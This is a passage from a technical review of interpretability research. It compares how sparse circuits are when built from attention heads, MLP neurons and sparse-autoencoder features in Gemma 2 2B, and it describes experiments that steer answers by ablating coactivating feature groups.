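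Wu and colleagues make the fullest case against explaining a whole task with a small set of components. People can phrase a task in countless ways, and if different phrasings use different circuits, no finite collection of prompts reveals them all. An intervention that works on known templates may fail on a new one. They regard this as a weakness of current models, because a person can solve all the versions with one procedure. They also tested whether the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues had merged these circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the models may just have used the same neurons for more purposes.

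Both positions could be right if a model uses few parts on each prompt but different parts on different prompts. If fifty templates each depend on ten components that no other template uses, ten components explain any one template, but the whole task needs 500. Li and Subramani found something like this when they used sparse-autoencoder features for the indirect-object task. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of learned patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once.

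In Gemma 2 2B, 256 features appeared in at least half of the per-prompt selections, and zeroing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Zeroing each prompt's own top 10% lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the template, while the features that determine the name vary from prompt to prompt. The comparison isn't quite even, since each prompt's own selection contained more than a thousand features.

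Plotting the joint effect on held-out prompts against the size limit would help to distinguish a behaviour concentrated in a few components from one spread across many, which a score at a single size can't do. In the example with 100 equal heads, the line rises steadily to 100. If eight heads produced most of the effect, it would rise steeply and then flatten.

### How the choice of unit changes the answer

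Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to repeat their main measurements on Gemma 2 2B with all three units. Here the specificity gap is a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

| Unit | Number in the model | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 234 | 91% to 100% | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 425,984 | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

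Features were as specific as neurons and only somewhat more consistent, with the difference in consistency coming mostly from addition. This gives some support to *Language model circuits are sparse in the neuron basis* (2026). Li and Subramani report that Arora and colleagues found in that paper that neuron circuits can be as sparse as feature circuits, so training a sparse autoencoder brings no benefit for this purpose.

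Li and Subramani's feature circuits were about ten times smaller than their neuron circuits, with 226 members on average instead of 2,242. The way they selected components can explain most of this difference. On each prompt, they kept 10% of all 239,616 neurons, but only 10% of the features that received a score, which numbered between 10,700 and 31,100. This selected 8 to 22 times as many neurons as features before the search compared any of them. A fair comparison would find the smallest circuit of each kind that reaches the same effect.

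Grouping features can produce a more stable unit. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for features that become active together. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts about the capitals, currencies and languages of ten countries, and kept the five most active features at each token in every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, then discarded features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. This left about 70 connected groups per prompt. Two or three of these groups had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest.

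Those groups usually corresponded to a country or a relation, such as "capital of". Prompts about China's capital and its currency gave the same group for China. Ablating that group changed the model's top answer for China's capital from "Beijing" (97% probability) to "Madrid" (39%). Deng and colleagues then defined each country's group as the features common to all its prompts, and tested these groups on questions in a new template. Ablating the group for the country in the question and amplifying another country's group produced the other country's answer in 96% of cases. Swapping relations in the same way worked in 92% of cases.

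This is a stronger test of generalisation than new prompts from an old template, and it shows that a small group of features can control an answer. The high consistency doesn't contradict Li and Subramani's low reuse, because Deng and colleagues discarded widely active features and kept only those that recurred, whereas Li and Subramani measured how much of each prompt's full selection recurred. As with the neurons that Ernst and colleagues steered, controlling the answer through these features doesn't establish that the model relies on them when it answers an ordinary question about China.
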